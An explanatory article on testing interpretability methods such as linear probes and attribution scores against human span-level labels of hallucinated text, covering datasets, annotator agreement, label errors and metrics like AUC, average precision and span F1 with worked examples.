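# Using Human Error Labels on Text Spans to Test Interpretability Methods

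## What does it mean to check an interpretability method against human error labels?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. Its methods produce claims such as "this word drove that answer" or "this pattern of internal activity correlates with false statements". Human error labels are marks that people put on a model's output to show which words, sentences or reasoning steps are wrong. To check a method against these labels, researchers run it on labeled text and see whether its scores pick out the same parts that people marked. They have tried this on machine translations, summaries, biographies and step-by-step solutions to problems.

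A biography makes the simplest case. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, worked with short lives of real people that ChatGPT had written. One contains the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." A reader checking it might well mark the whole sentence as false. But the date is right and only the place is wrong. Yeh and colleagues had a list of the single facts in each biography, with a verdict on each, and they carried the verdicts back to the words, so that "Ramos Mejia" got a mark and "March 9, 1941" did not. This is a span label: a mark on the particular words of an output that are wrong. (GPT-4o drafted the labels and the researchers corrected them by hand, so even "human" labels can have a machine somewhere in their history.)

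Suppose a method gives every word of that sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be false. We can easily check whether the score is high on "Ramos Mejia" and low on the date. It is harder to say what we could conclude from that pattern about the method, or about the model that wrote the sentence.

Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported, but studies define the term differently. Yeh and colleagues count content that is factually incorrect or unsupported. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) counts anything the supplied source text does not support, even if it is true. Under this definition, if a story mentions a Nubian goat and the summary adds that this is a British breed, the addition is a hallucination even though it is correct. The same score on the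 same words could therefore count as a hit in one study and a false alarm in the other.

### Why researchers want such labels

Anyone with access to a model can log every number it computes, but nobody has a record, in terms a person can follow, of which numbers made the difference to a given answer. As a result, there is usually nothing independent to check an explanation against. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) compares this to judging a clustering of data without knowing the correct groups. According to the paper, evaluators rely instead on internal properties of the explanation, and the resulting metrics are unstable. Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median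 rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Researchers commonly substitute for the missing record in two ways. They can build artificial data in which they control what matters, for instance by removing the wings from drawings of birds to see how much a classifier's prediction changes, or they can ask people. Error marks are an appealing source of human judgments because someone has often already made them for another purpose, as with the fact-checks that Yeh and colleagues reused.

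But the human marks may not be the right ground truth for explaining a model's prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the true label from the features that influenced the model's prediction. "Ramos Mejia" is the reason the sentence is false, but it may not be the reason a model calls it false. A model that had learned to label every sentence about a birthplace as false would get this sentence right for a bad reason. An accurate explanation of its prediction would point to "born" and "in" rather than the words the human marked.

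### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models operate on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). "Mejia", for example, might well be two tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

Inside the model each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as adding to what is already there:

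new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from the token's own position and earlier positions. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position without using other positions. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state.

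In models of this kind, a token cannot attend to later tokens. The hidden state at "born" therefore contains nothing from the words "Ramos Mejia", though it may carry some trace of what the model is about to write. An annotator reads the whole sentence before marking the error, so the marked token may not be the one where the error appears in the hidden states, as CH-Wang and colleagues warn.

### Probes

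A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Here the property is "this token lies inside a marked span". The linear version is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the hidden state of one token at a chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, sums the products, and adds b. The sigmoid function then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

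Training needs text with marked spans, in which every token inside a span is labelled 1 and every other token 0. An optimiser adjusts w and b to reduce the total penalty, which is the sum of −log p for each marked token and −log(1 − p) for each unmarked one. With natural logarithms, a marked token that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3. The language model does not change during this training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, stress that their probes do not affect the model's own training and measure only how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at a given layer.

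The training recipe also has some say in where the scores end up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, who built probes for long answers of much the same kind as the biographies, point out that labeled spans are often longer than the error. In "born in 2002" perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. Training every token of the span toward 1 would then punish the probe for being precise. They therefore mix two penalties:

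loss = (1 − ω) × (penalty on every token) + ω × (penalty on the highest score in each span)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. Early on, every token in a false span should score high, but by the end one high-scoring token is enough. Every token in a correct span should score low throughout. A sharp peak on "02" is therefore partly a result of the loss function and may not show where the model detects the mistake. The labels in this study come mainly from another language model with web search, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of 50 sampled spans.

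### Attribution methods

An attribution method divides the credit for one of a model's outputs among the inputs. A language model's inputs are tokens, so each token gets a score for how much it contributed to that output.

The simplest example is gradient times input. Pick an output number f, say the model's raw score for writing "Ramos" as the next token. For each earlier token, with embedding x, the gradient records how fast f would change if one nudged each number in x. The token's contribution is the dot product of the two:

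contribution = gradient of f with respect to x · x

Ferrando and colleagues note that gradients can saturate. For example, the function f = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Other methods instead delete a token and measure how far the output drops, but it is unclear what a text with a missing word should mean to the model. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

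In the biography, an attribution that explains why the model wrote "Ramos" assigns scores to the tokens before it, such as the man's name, "born" and "in". "Ramos" itself gets no score because it is the output being explained, so the scores cannot be compared with a human error label on "Ramos Mejia". Researchers instead need an output that depends on the false words as input. They can get one by giving the finished text to a model that evaluates it, for example by scoring the quality of a translation, and attributing that evaluation to the words in the text. The attribution then explains the output of the model that judged the text, which may not be the model that wrote it.

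### Why a match means different things for the two

An attribution explains an output of the model under study and is usually not fitted to the human error labels. If it gives high scores to the words people marked as errors, that is some evidence that the model relied on those words. If it gives high scores to other words, the labels alone can't show whether the method misdescribed the model or the model actually relied on those other words.

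A probe is a new classifier, trained separately from the model it examines. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the gap between the probe and the original model a "disconnect". A good probe score shows that the hidden states carry information about a property, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that later layers may never access this information. The information also may not be specific to the model that wrote the text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports that another model's hidden states can locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as the writing model's own.

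Testing a probe on the same kind of marks it was trained on is also somewhat circular. CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators mark each text, counted a token as hallucinated if at least two of them had included it, then trained on 70% of the data and tested on 20%. A good result on that test is evidence that the probe can predict these annotators' marks on new text, including any habits they had. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects a general signal for error. The F1 of their best probe for news summaries (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.75 to 0.17 when they tested it on errors people had planted by editing instead of errors the model had made by itself. Both scores were for the easier task of detecting whether a summary contained any hallucination at all. The researchers suspect that different annotation instructions for the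 two sets explain part of the drop, which somewhat supports the concern that the probe learned to predict how particular annotators mark text.

A probe can also pick up a feature that only correlates with error. In Yeh and colleagues' biography data, 9% of the first six words of a sentence are hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. A rule based only on a word's position in the sentence would therefore predict the error labels better than chance, without access to hidden states. For this reason, a probe should be compared with a text-only baseline, a predictor that receives only the written words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a related failure, in which probes for truth did poorly on negated sentences even after training on the positive versions and on other negated examples. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the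 training sets but not elsewhere.

Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang that trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts the resulting score from the score on the real labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels, it is probably memorising. The control does not catch a probe that uses the sentence-position rule, though, because position does predict the marks.

### Three claims a match might support

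If the score does rise on "Ramos Mejia", someone might conclude that the method detects errors, that it locates them, or that it describes the model's own computation. These claims need different evidence, so we have to judge each experiment against each claim separately.

Detection means deciding whether an output contains any error. A method can do this if it scores biographies with errors higher than biographies without them, regardless of where in the text the score rises.

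Localization means identifying which words in a sentence are wrong. Within the same sentence, the error "Ramos Mejia" must score higher than the correct date "March 9, 1941". A method can be good at detecting false sentences and still fail at this. If its score rose only at the full stop of every false sentence, it would separate false sentences from true ones perfectly without flagging any of the wrong words.

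The claim about the model's own computation concerns faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Agreement with human labels appears to measure plausibility, and they argue that human labels should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

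Testing faithfulness usually means interfering with the model. For a probe, Barez and colleagues describe a procedure called amnesic probing, which removes from the hidden state whatever lies along the probe's weight vector:

h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The model then continues its computation from h_new. If its behaviour gets substantially worse, the model was probably using the information that the probe relied on, although the removal can also damage other information that lies along the same direction. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may not have been using that information, or it may have had a second copy elsewhere.

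## What do annotators mark, and how far do they agree?

Datasets of human error labels differ a lot in what a mark means and in how many marks are wrong. Both affect what we can conclude when an interpretability method's results match the labels.

### What a mark can mean

A mark in the biographies means that the text is false, so an annotator has to look up, for example, whether someone was born in Ramos Mejia. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators only to compare each text with the source the model had received. This is easier to define, but it leads to some odd marks. In one of their tasks, the model had to use the fact that three strikes in a row in bowling are called a "turkey". If the reply was "yea it is pretty hard, four consecutive strikes is known as a turkey", annotators had to mark only "four" and ignore the opinion. If the reply was just "yea it is pretty hard", they had to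 mark all of it, because it didn't use the fact. A probe that gave "yea it is pretty hard" a low score both times would lose points on the second reply, but it is hard to call that a failure to detect errors.

In translation, an error is a mismatch with the original sentence. In *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021), annotators rated each translation on a slider and then highlighted the words that explained any rating short of perfect. An older method has someone correct the translation and counts the changed words as errors. The two methods can give very different marks. One system translated a Romanian sentence as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", but in the original the troops pursue the retreating Austrians. All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", and two of them highlighted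 "Austria" and "in". The corrected version also moved the date to the front, so the older method labeled every word an error. Across the Romanian–English data, the older method flagged 22% of the translated words, while direct highlighting flagged 13%.

A mark can also mean only that an annotator disliked a passage. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in a model's answers and tick their reasons. Only three of the 19 listed reasons for disliking a passage concern wrong facts or misused sources. The others include being too wordy and just copying the source without adding insight, which is a complaint about text that the source supports. The highlights are also long, at roughly 80 words each (about 115,000 words in 1,448 highlights).

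Keeping only the highlights that came with a factual reason could still leave errors unmarked, because the researchers did not ask annotators to mark every fault. If a method flagged one of these errors, it would be wrongly counted as a false alarm. Agreement on exact spans was negligible. The researchers treat this as information about the range of people's preferences, which seems reasonable for training a model to please different people but doesn't help much with locating errors.

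### Who marked the main datasets

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) merged six datasets with span labels into one benchmark of 6,461 outputs. The first three datasets below are part of it. The fourth is the set of long answers that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes.

| Dataset | Text | What a mark means | Who made the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data, all written from supplied evidence | The evidence contradicts these words or does not support them | People |
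| Mu-SHROOM (SemEval-2025) | Answers to open questions in 14 languages | The answer is hallucinated at these words | People |
| HalluEntity | 157 biographies by ChatGPT | These words express a false fact | GPT-4o, with corrections by the researchers |
| LongFact++ | Long factual answers by Llama and other models | A web search did not confirm this name, date, number or citation | Claude 4 Sonnet |

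The share of words that annotators mark varies widely between datasets. By Huang and Lane's count, it averages 3% in RAGTruth's summaries and 33% in Mu-SHROOM's English answers. Differences between the models that wrote the texts probably explain part of this gap, but Huang and Lane think that differences in annotation guidelines contribute too. Merging datasets can also hide distinctions. FaithBench's annotators sorted spans into "questionable", "benign" and "unwanted", but Huang and Lane's benchmark, which includes FaithBench, reduces these labels to hallucinated or not.

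Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) published the biography data from the previous section as *HalluEntity*. Its marks are based on verdicts about whole facts, so if "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949" is false, the entire date is marked, even if only the year is wrong. About 12% of the prepositions in the data are inside marked spans, although a word like "in" is rarely false by itself.

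For LongFact++, Claude could label each entity as supported, not supported, or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues count the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can be marked as an error because the search found nothing about it. The researchers also told Claude to look for clear fabrications rather than small technicalities, so the labels probably leave out some minor errors.

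### Where a mark should start and stop

CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark minimal spans, the smallest stretches of text that would have to change for the source to support the output. If a summary puts the 34-year-old skier Simone Origone "in his twenties", annotators mark only "twenties". If it adds that he has won the world record "more than twice", when he has won it exactly twice, they mark only "more than".

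The researchers ran a pilot with 17 annotators and revised the guidelines based on the mistakes they made. Annotators still usually agreed on which item was wrong but differed on where the error started and ended. In one restaurant description, one annotator marked "high rated" and another only "high".

I think the problem is that the smallest repair to a sentence often depends on which correct version the annotator has in mind. If a sentence wrongly gives a restaurant a "high rating", replacing "high" is enough when the true rating is low, but both words have to be removed when the restaurant has no rating.

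Other datasets have much wider marks. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENOKI* that annotators frequently mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the error itself. In one of their examples, a Mu-SHROOM answer about the history of collage, the reference mark covers "5th century BC, in the form of wall paintings in Pompeii". Three annotators marked "5th century BC", another marked just the "5", and three marked "wall paintings in Pompeii". None of these marks includes "in the form of", so if the reference mark is a union of the individual marks, as the researchers say, at least one other annotator must have included those words.

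Their other example is a RAGTruth summary that calls Waze, Google's traffic app, the leading cause of felonious deaths among police officers. According to the source article, the leading cause is ambush attacks. The reference mark covers the whole 118-character sentence, but Rykov and colleagues locate the error in the word "Waze" alone. A method that scored only "Waze" highly would cover about 3% of the mark.

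These two examples are hand-picked, and the researchers use them to justify a scoring rule that is more lenient toward narrow predictions like their own system's. The examples show that both datasets contain over-wide marks, but not how common those marks are.

### Errors with no clear place

Annotators can't highlight words that a translation leaves out, so Fomicheva and colleagues had them mark the untranslated words in the original sentence. A method that scores only the words in the translation can't match these marks.

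Leaving one word out of a summary can make a true statement misleading. The guidelines by CH-Wang and colleagues discuss an article in which forecasters first predict 13 to 20 storms and later lower this to 13 to 19. A summary that gives only the first forecast counts as a hallucination unless it adds "initially". We could repair the summary by inserting that word, but this leaves no existing word to mark as the error. If we changed "20" to "19" instead, we would mark a number that appears in the article.

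Reversed conclusions raise a similar problem. Suppose a trial found that a drug did not reduce deaths, but a summary leaves out the "not" and says that it reduced deaths. An annotator could reasonably mark "reduced", "reduced deaths", or the whole claim. CH-Wang and colleagues report a disagreement like this over the sentence "The taxi driver was not at fault." One annotator marked only "The taxi driver", as if the sentence named the wrong person, while another's mark extended into the verdict.

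A phrase can also be wrong as a whole when each of its parts is fine separately. Obeso and colleagues found that Claude sometimes marked long phrases such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, but the claim that this person joined it in that year may be false. Such long spans are a minority. In their test data, half of the marked or checked spans had five tokens or fewer, and 90% had 13 or fewer. But within such a phrase there may be no token more wrong than the others, so it is unclear which tokens a precise method should highlight.

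### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is misleading for span labels because most words are not errors. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 words and each marks 100 of them at random. They would still agree on about 820 words, 810 of which neither of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If our two annotators agree on 910 words, κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They agree on 91% of all words, but only 55 of the 100 words each annotator marked are the same. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

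CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for chat replies and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. These figures measure agreement on whether a text contains any hallucination, so much of the disagreement arises before annotators mark where one starts and ends. News summaries are probably the hardest because annotators must check them against a long article.

The researchers also had another professional annotator study the existing marks and then label the test set. On news summaries, the annotator's F1 for identifying texts with a hallucination was 0.55, compared with 0.43 for flipping a suitably biased coin. The annotator's F1 for locating the marks, with partial credit for overlaps, was 0.40. A method with similar scores may therefore perform about as well as a trained person.

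For translations, Fomicheva and colleagues measured agreement on individual words. Average kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 for Estonian source words to 0.67 for English words translated from Romanian. They compare this with 0.25 to 0.34 in an earlier study of Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which annotators also sort errors into detailed types. This is some evidence that annotators mark errors more consistently when they only highlight them, but the two studies used different texts and annotators, and people can disagree in more ways when there are more categories.

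Rykov and colleagues had two people mark 100 long answers and got a kappa of 0.58 on individual characters, with raw agreement of about 80%. Raw agreement was lower than in the example above, but kappa was higher because chance agreement works out to only about 52%. That would happen if the annotators had marked a large part of the text. The researchers' automatic labels, checked against the reconciled human marks, had an F1 of 0.87 for which sentences contained an error and 0.57 for the exact spans. We should expect some gap, since sentences are easier to match than spans, but this one is large enough to matter for anyone using such labels to test localization.

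### How many marks are wrong?

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct marks, because annotators can share a mistake. Obeso and colleagues audited the LongFact++ labels in two ways. In the first, described in the previous section, a person agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 92%. The check covered only entities Claude had picked out, so it can't reveal errors Claude missed.

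The second audit used errors planted at known places. A model rewrote Wikipedia passages as dialogue and inserted 904 false details across 100 texts. Claude flagged 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%. It gave the right verdict on every planted error it selected for checking, and missed the other 175 because it had not selected them. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

This false-positive rate matters more when errors are rarer. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, Claude would, at these rates, flag about 161 of them and 126 of the 800 true ones, so 44% of its marks would be on correct text. If only 100 were false, most would be. These rates may not carry over to natural errors. Obeso and colleagues expect Wikipedia material to be easier to verify than what models usually write, so the real labels could be worse.

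Human marks can be wrong, and Huang and Lane tried to estimate how often. They had GPT-5-mini list the unsupported passages in every output in their benchmark, then compared its lists with the 10,066 reference marks. The lists included at least part of 7,542 marks. They had GPT-5.4 classify why the other 2,524 had no match, and it attributed 64% of them to labeling error.

This category covers 64% of the human marks that the detector missed. It includes marks on text that the source supports, duplicate marks, fragments, and cases where the detector may have found the same error at a different boundary, so the 64% is not the share of marks that are wrong. A fragment of a correct mark, for example, complicates scoring, but the annotator who made it still noticed a real error.

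There are other reasons to be careful with the figure:

- Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, and Huang and Lane themselves call them approximate.
- The judge and the detector are both GPT-5 models. They may share blind spots, in which case the judge would tend to side with the detector against the annotator.
- The judge did not assess the 7,542 marks that the detector did find. Without that comparison, we don't know how often it would call an ordinary mark an error.
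- For three of the six datasets, including HalluEntity and Mu-SHROOM, GPT-5 retrieved the reference text later. A mark could look wrong against this text and still be right according to what the annotator had read.

Even if we accept every verdict, 64% of 2,524 is about 1,600 marks, or 16% of the total. I take this as a sign that questionable marks are common enough to affect results, not as an estimate of their number. The true share could be higher, since some of the marks the detector matched may also be wrong. For a better estimate, people would need to recheck a random sample of both groups without knowing which group each mark came from.

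### Majority votes and soft labels

When several people mark the same text, researchers usually combine their marks by majority vote. In the Serbian example, a vote keeps "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" and drops "20 August", which only one of the three annotators had highlighted. Soft labels instead record the share of annotators who highlighted each piece of text: 1 for "withdrawal", 2/3 for "Austria" and "in", and 1/3 for "20 August".

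Fomicheva and colleagues used the vote for their official scores but suggest that the shares may indicate how serious an error is, since everyone should notice the worst ones. This seems plausible, but a share of 1/3 could also mean that one annotator was careless, or more careful than the others.

Voting word by word can also miss errors that have no clear location. Suppose three annotators all think that "The taxi driver was not at fault" is wrong, but one marks "taxi", another "not" and the third "fault". No word gets two votes, so the sentence is left unmarked even though all three saw an error in it. Soft labels would give each of the three words a value of 1/3.

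Researchers can train on soft labels with almost the same penalty that a probe uses for yes-or-no labels. If a is the share of annotators who marked a token and p is the predicted score, the penalty is

−a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = a. The classifier therefore learns to predict the fraction of annotators who would mark the token, so a score of 0.33 on "20 August" would be correct.

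Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, train this way on solutions to mathematics problems, but their annotators are all models. Four models mark each training solution, and the label is a weighted average of their marks. For the test data, the researchers average the marks of GPT-5 and o3 and convert the result to yes-or-no labels with a cutoff of 0.5. GPT-5's marks reach an F1 of only 84% to 88% against these labels, which it helped to make. Human raters gave the mathematics labels 4.63 out of 5 for quality, which is encouraging, but a rater may accept a boundary that they would have drawn elsewhere. The soft scores also reflect differences between models and between runs, which may have little to do with where people would disagree.

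Soft labels record the share of human annotators who marked each word as an error, so we can use them to test whether an interpretability method gives higher scores to words that more annotators marked. For example, all three annotators marked "withdrawal" and two marked "Austria", so we can check whether the method scores "withdrawal" higher. A majority vote would hide this difference because it labels both words as errors.

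## How is the match between scores and marked spans measured?

Suppose a model writes this about the Eiffel Tower: "The tower was finished in 1889 and designed by Gaudi." The date is right, but Gaudi had nothing to do with the tower. A method gives the words these scores (treating each word as one token):

| The | tower | was | finished | in | 1889 | and | designed | by | Gaudi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
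| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The method has clearly found the error, but if an annotator marked "designed by Gaudi", common measures give the match a score anywhere from 0.5 to a perfect 1.

### Ranking the tokens

AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a random marked token scores higher than a random unmarked one, with ties counting as half:

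AUC = (pairs where the marked token scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs of a marked and an unmarked token)

Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Our sentence has three marked and seven unmarked words, which make 21 pairs of one marked and one unmarked word. "Gaudi" scores higher than all seven unmarked words, "designed" scores higher than six of them and "by" scores higher than five, so the AUC is 18/21, or 0.86.

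AUC can look too good when marks are rare. Say that 10 of 1,000 tokens have a mark, and 20 unmarked tokens score higher than all 10. The AUC is still 0.98, although a reader who checked the 20 highest-scoring tokens would find no errors at all. Average precision is more sensitive to this. To compute it, go down the ranking, note at each marked token what share of the tokens so far are marked, and average these shares:

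average precision = (1/M) × sum over the M marked tokens of (marked tokens so far / tokens so far)

This comes to only 0.21 for the 1,000 tokens. In the tower sentence, the marked words rank first, third and fifth, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76.

Two simpler measures use only the highest-scoring tokens. Recall at K is the share of marked tokens that are among the K highest-scoring tokens, where K is the number of marked tokens. The top three tokens in our sentence are "Gaudi", "1889" and "designed", so recall at 3 is 2/3. Top-1 accuracy is the share of sentences in which the highest-scoring token is marked, and our sentence counts as a success.

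Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, use all four measures. They compute each measure separately for each sentence and then average the results, because attribution scores from different sentences may not be on the same scale.

Pooling tokens from all sentences would also mix detection with localization. Suppose a method gives 0.9 to every word of a false sentence and 0.1 to every word of a true one. Within the false sentence, every pair of marked and unmarked words is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooling a ten-word false sentence that has three marked words with a ten-word true sentence raises the AUC to 0.79, even though the method still can't identify which words are wrong. Computing the AUC per sentence avoids this, but it leaves out sentences with no marked words, so it doesn't measure false alarms in correct text.

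### Scoring whole spans

Sometimes researchers want a yes-or-no decision about each word, which requires a threshold. Consecutive words above the threshold form a flagged span. CH-Wang and colleagues compare flagged and marked spans with a version of F1 that gives partial credit:

- precision p = the average, over flagged spans, of the share of the span's tokens that lie inside a mark
- recall r = the average, over marked spans, of the share of the span's tokens that the method flagged
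- F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

They prefer this to token-level F1, which would give long spans more weight than short ones. They also consider requiring exact boundaries too strict, since their own annotators often disagreed about where spans begin and end.

At a threshold of 0.5, our method flags only "Gaudi". Precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. If we lower the threshold to 0.11, the method flags "in 1889" and "designed by Gaudi". Precision falls to 1/2, but recall rises to 1 and F1 to 0.67, even though it now flags a correct date.

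Rykov and colleagues use a different rule, which they call Span Coverage F1. A flagged span counts as correct if it lies entirely inside a mark, and a mark counts as found if it contains at least one whole flagged span. Flagging "Gaudi" alone therefore scores 1, but flagging "and designed by Gaudi" scores 0 because "and" is outside the mark. With partial credit, the second prediction would score 0.86.

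This choice can matter a lot when comparing systems. On the English part of Mu-SHROOM, Rykov and colleagues report a Span Coverage F1 of 0.52 for their own system and 0.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On HalluEntity, where systems only have to score units of text that are already marked out, the AUCs were 0.80 for their system and 0.78 for GPT-5.2. The datasets differ, and a gap in average precision remained on HalluEntity (0.55 against 0.37), so the need to find span boundaries probably doesn't explain the whole difference on Mu-SHROOM. Still, the Mu-SHROOM scores don't show that one system finds nine times as many errors as the other.

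Obeso and colleagues avoid boundaries in another way. They give each span the score of its highest token:

score of a span = the maximum score of any token in it

They then compute AUC over spans instead of tokens. "Designed by Gaudi" scores 0.90 and "1889" scores 0.40, so the false span correctly ranks above the true one. This is a sensible way to test whether a probe can tell false entities from true ones, but a weaker test of localization, because the annotator has already picked the spans to compare and high scores on words outside them don't lower the AUC.

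Taking the maximum also favors long spans. If token scores were random, the highest score among a 13-token false span and a 5-token true span would be equally likely to fall on any of the 18 tokens. It would fall in the false span 13 times out of 18, giving an AUC of 0.72 by chance. Obeso and colleagues note that their longer spans often come from errors with no single wrong entity, so false spans may well be longer on average in their data. A baseline that scores each span by its length would show how much this matters.

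Something similar may have happened in the translation study, where random scores had an average AUC of 0.52 to 0.56 instead of 0.5. The model splits some words into several pieces, and Fomicheva and colleagues gave each word the score of its highest-scoring piece. If they did the same with the random scores, long words would tend to score higher, and long words may also be harder to translate.

### What the boundaries do to the result

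If the annotator had marked only "Gaudi", four of these seven measures would change:

| Measure | "designed by Gaudi" marked | Only "Gaudi" marked |
|---|---|---|
| AUC over tokens | 0.86 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.76 | 1 |
| Recall at K | 0.67 (K = 3) | 1 (K = 1) |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| F1 with partial credit, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Span Coverage F1, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the marked span (highest token) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

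The model and the method are the same in both columns. F1 doubles in the second because the annotator left out two harmless words. A mark that also included "and" would lower the AUC from 0.86 to 0.75. So a low F1 or AUC can mean that the method gave high scores to the wrong words or that the annotation guidelines called for wide marks, and we can't tell which from the number alone. It is also risky to compare a method's F1 on a dataset of minimal spans with its F1 on a dataset where people marked whole clauses.

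The lenient measures don't suit every purpose, because they don't show which word in a marked span got the high score. If the method had given its 0.90 to "by" instead of "Gaudi", and had given "Gaudi" 0.12, Span Coverage F1 and the highest-token score would be the same. The difference hardly matters for a tool that warns readers about false clauses, but it is important for a claim about what a model responds to, and only minimal marks can reveal it.

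### How often would a random guess hit?

A match means less when random scores would often produce it too. In the translations that Fomicheva and colleagues used, random scores ranked a word marked as an error highest in 40% of Romanian–English sentences and 76% of Nepali–English sentences, which had many more errors. A top-1 accuracy of 0.80 would therefore be twice the chance rate for Romanian–English but barely above it for Nepali–English.

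A random method also does well on the partial-credit F1 wherever annotators marked a large part of the text, because flagging everything gives perfect recall. CH-Wang and colleagues tested a method that flags tokens at random, with the probability tuned to give the best F1. It scored 0.13 on restaurant descriptions, 0.31 on news summaries and 0.75 on chat replies.

Large units also hit errors by chance. A method that points to a whole sentence will touch the wrong word far more often than one that points to a single word. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, correct for this by comparing each method with a random choice among its own units:

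lift = (share of texts where the top-ranked unit touches the error) − (chance that a random unit from the same method touches it)

A language model planted one error in each of a set of medical statements that the evidence supported, and the location of each error was recorded. There were 75 errors of each of four types: a swapped entity, a changed relation, a wrong mechanism and an invented fact. Five texts were dropped because their error contained no usable content word, which left 295.

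The researchers tested four detectors. The first checks each clause against the evidence with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with other answers sampled from a model. FAVA is a language model trained to mark errors. AdaTriple, their own earlier system, turns the text into a knowledge graph of triples (subject, relation, object) and checks each triple.

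| Detector | Unit | Errors that some unit touches | Top unit touches the error | Random unit | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause entailment | Clause | 99.7% | 62.0% | 41.7% | +20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 100% | 81.4% | 68.7% | +12.6 |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 59.3% | 39.3% | 36.0% | +3.3 (not significant) |

SelfCheckGPT has the best raw hit rate, but a randomly chosen sentence would overlap the error 69% of the time. FAVA flagged a span that overlapped the error in 55.3% of texts, compared with about 18.8% for random flags. That difference of 36.5 percentage points isn't directly comparable with the lifts in the table, because FAVA doesn't rank its spans and any flagged span could count as a hit.

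Lift does not make the methods fully comparable either. A sentence method that starts from 68.7% can gain at most 31.3 points, and SelfCheckGPT gained 40% of that. The clause method gained 35% of a possible 58.3 points, so SelfCheckGPT is slightly ahead by this measure. The definition of "touching" is also loose, because a unit needs to share only one content word of at least four letters with the error, and a long clause gets as much credit as the wrong word alone.

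Chen and colleagues blame AdaTriple's result on low coverage, since it often produced no triple that contained the error. When the planted error was the word "Norway", for example, it extracted no triples. Low coverage is clearly part of the problem, but the table suggests that the ranking was also poor. Among texts where at least one triple touched the error, the top-ranked triple did so 66% of the time, compared with 61% for a random triple. The standard error on the overall lift is 2.8 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with a benefit of up to about 9 points.

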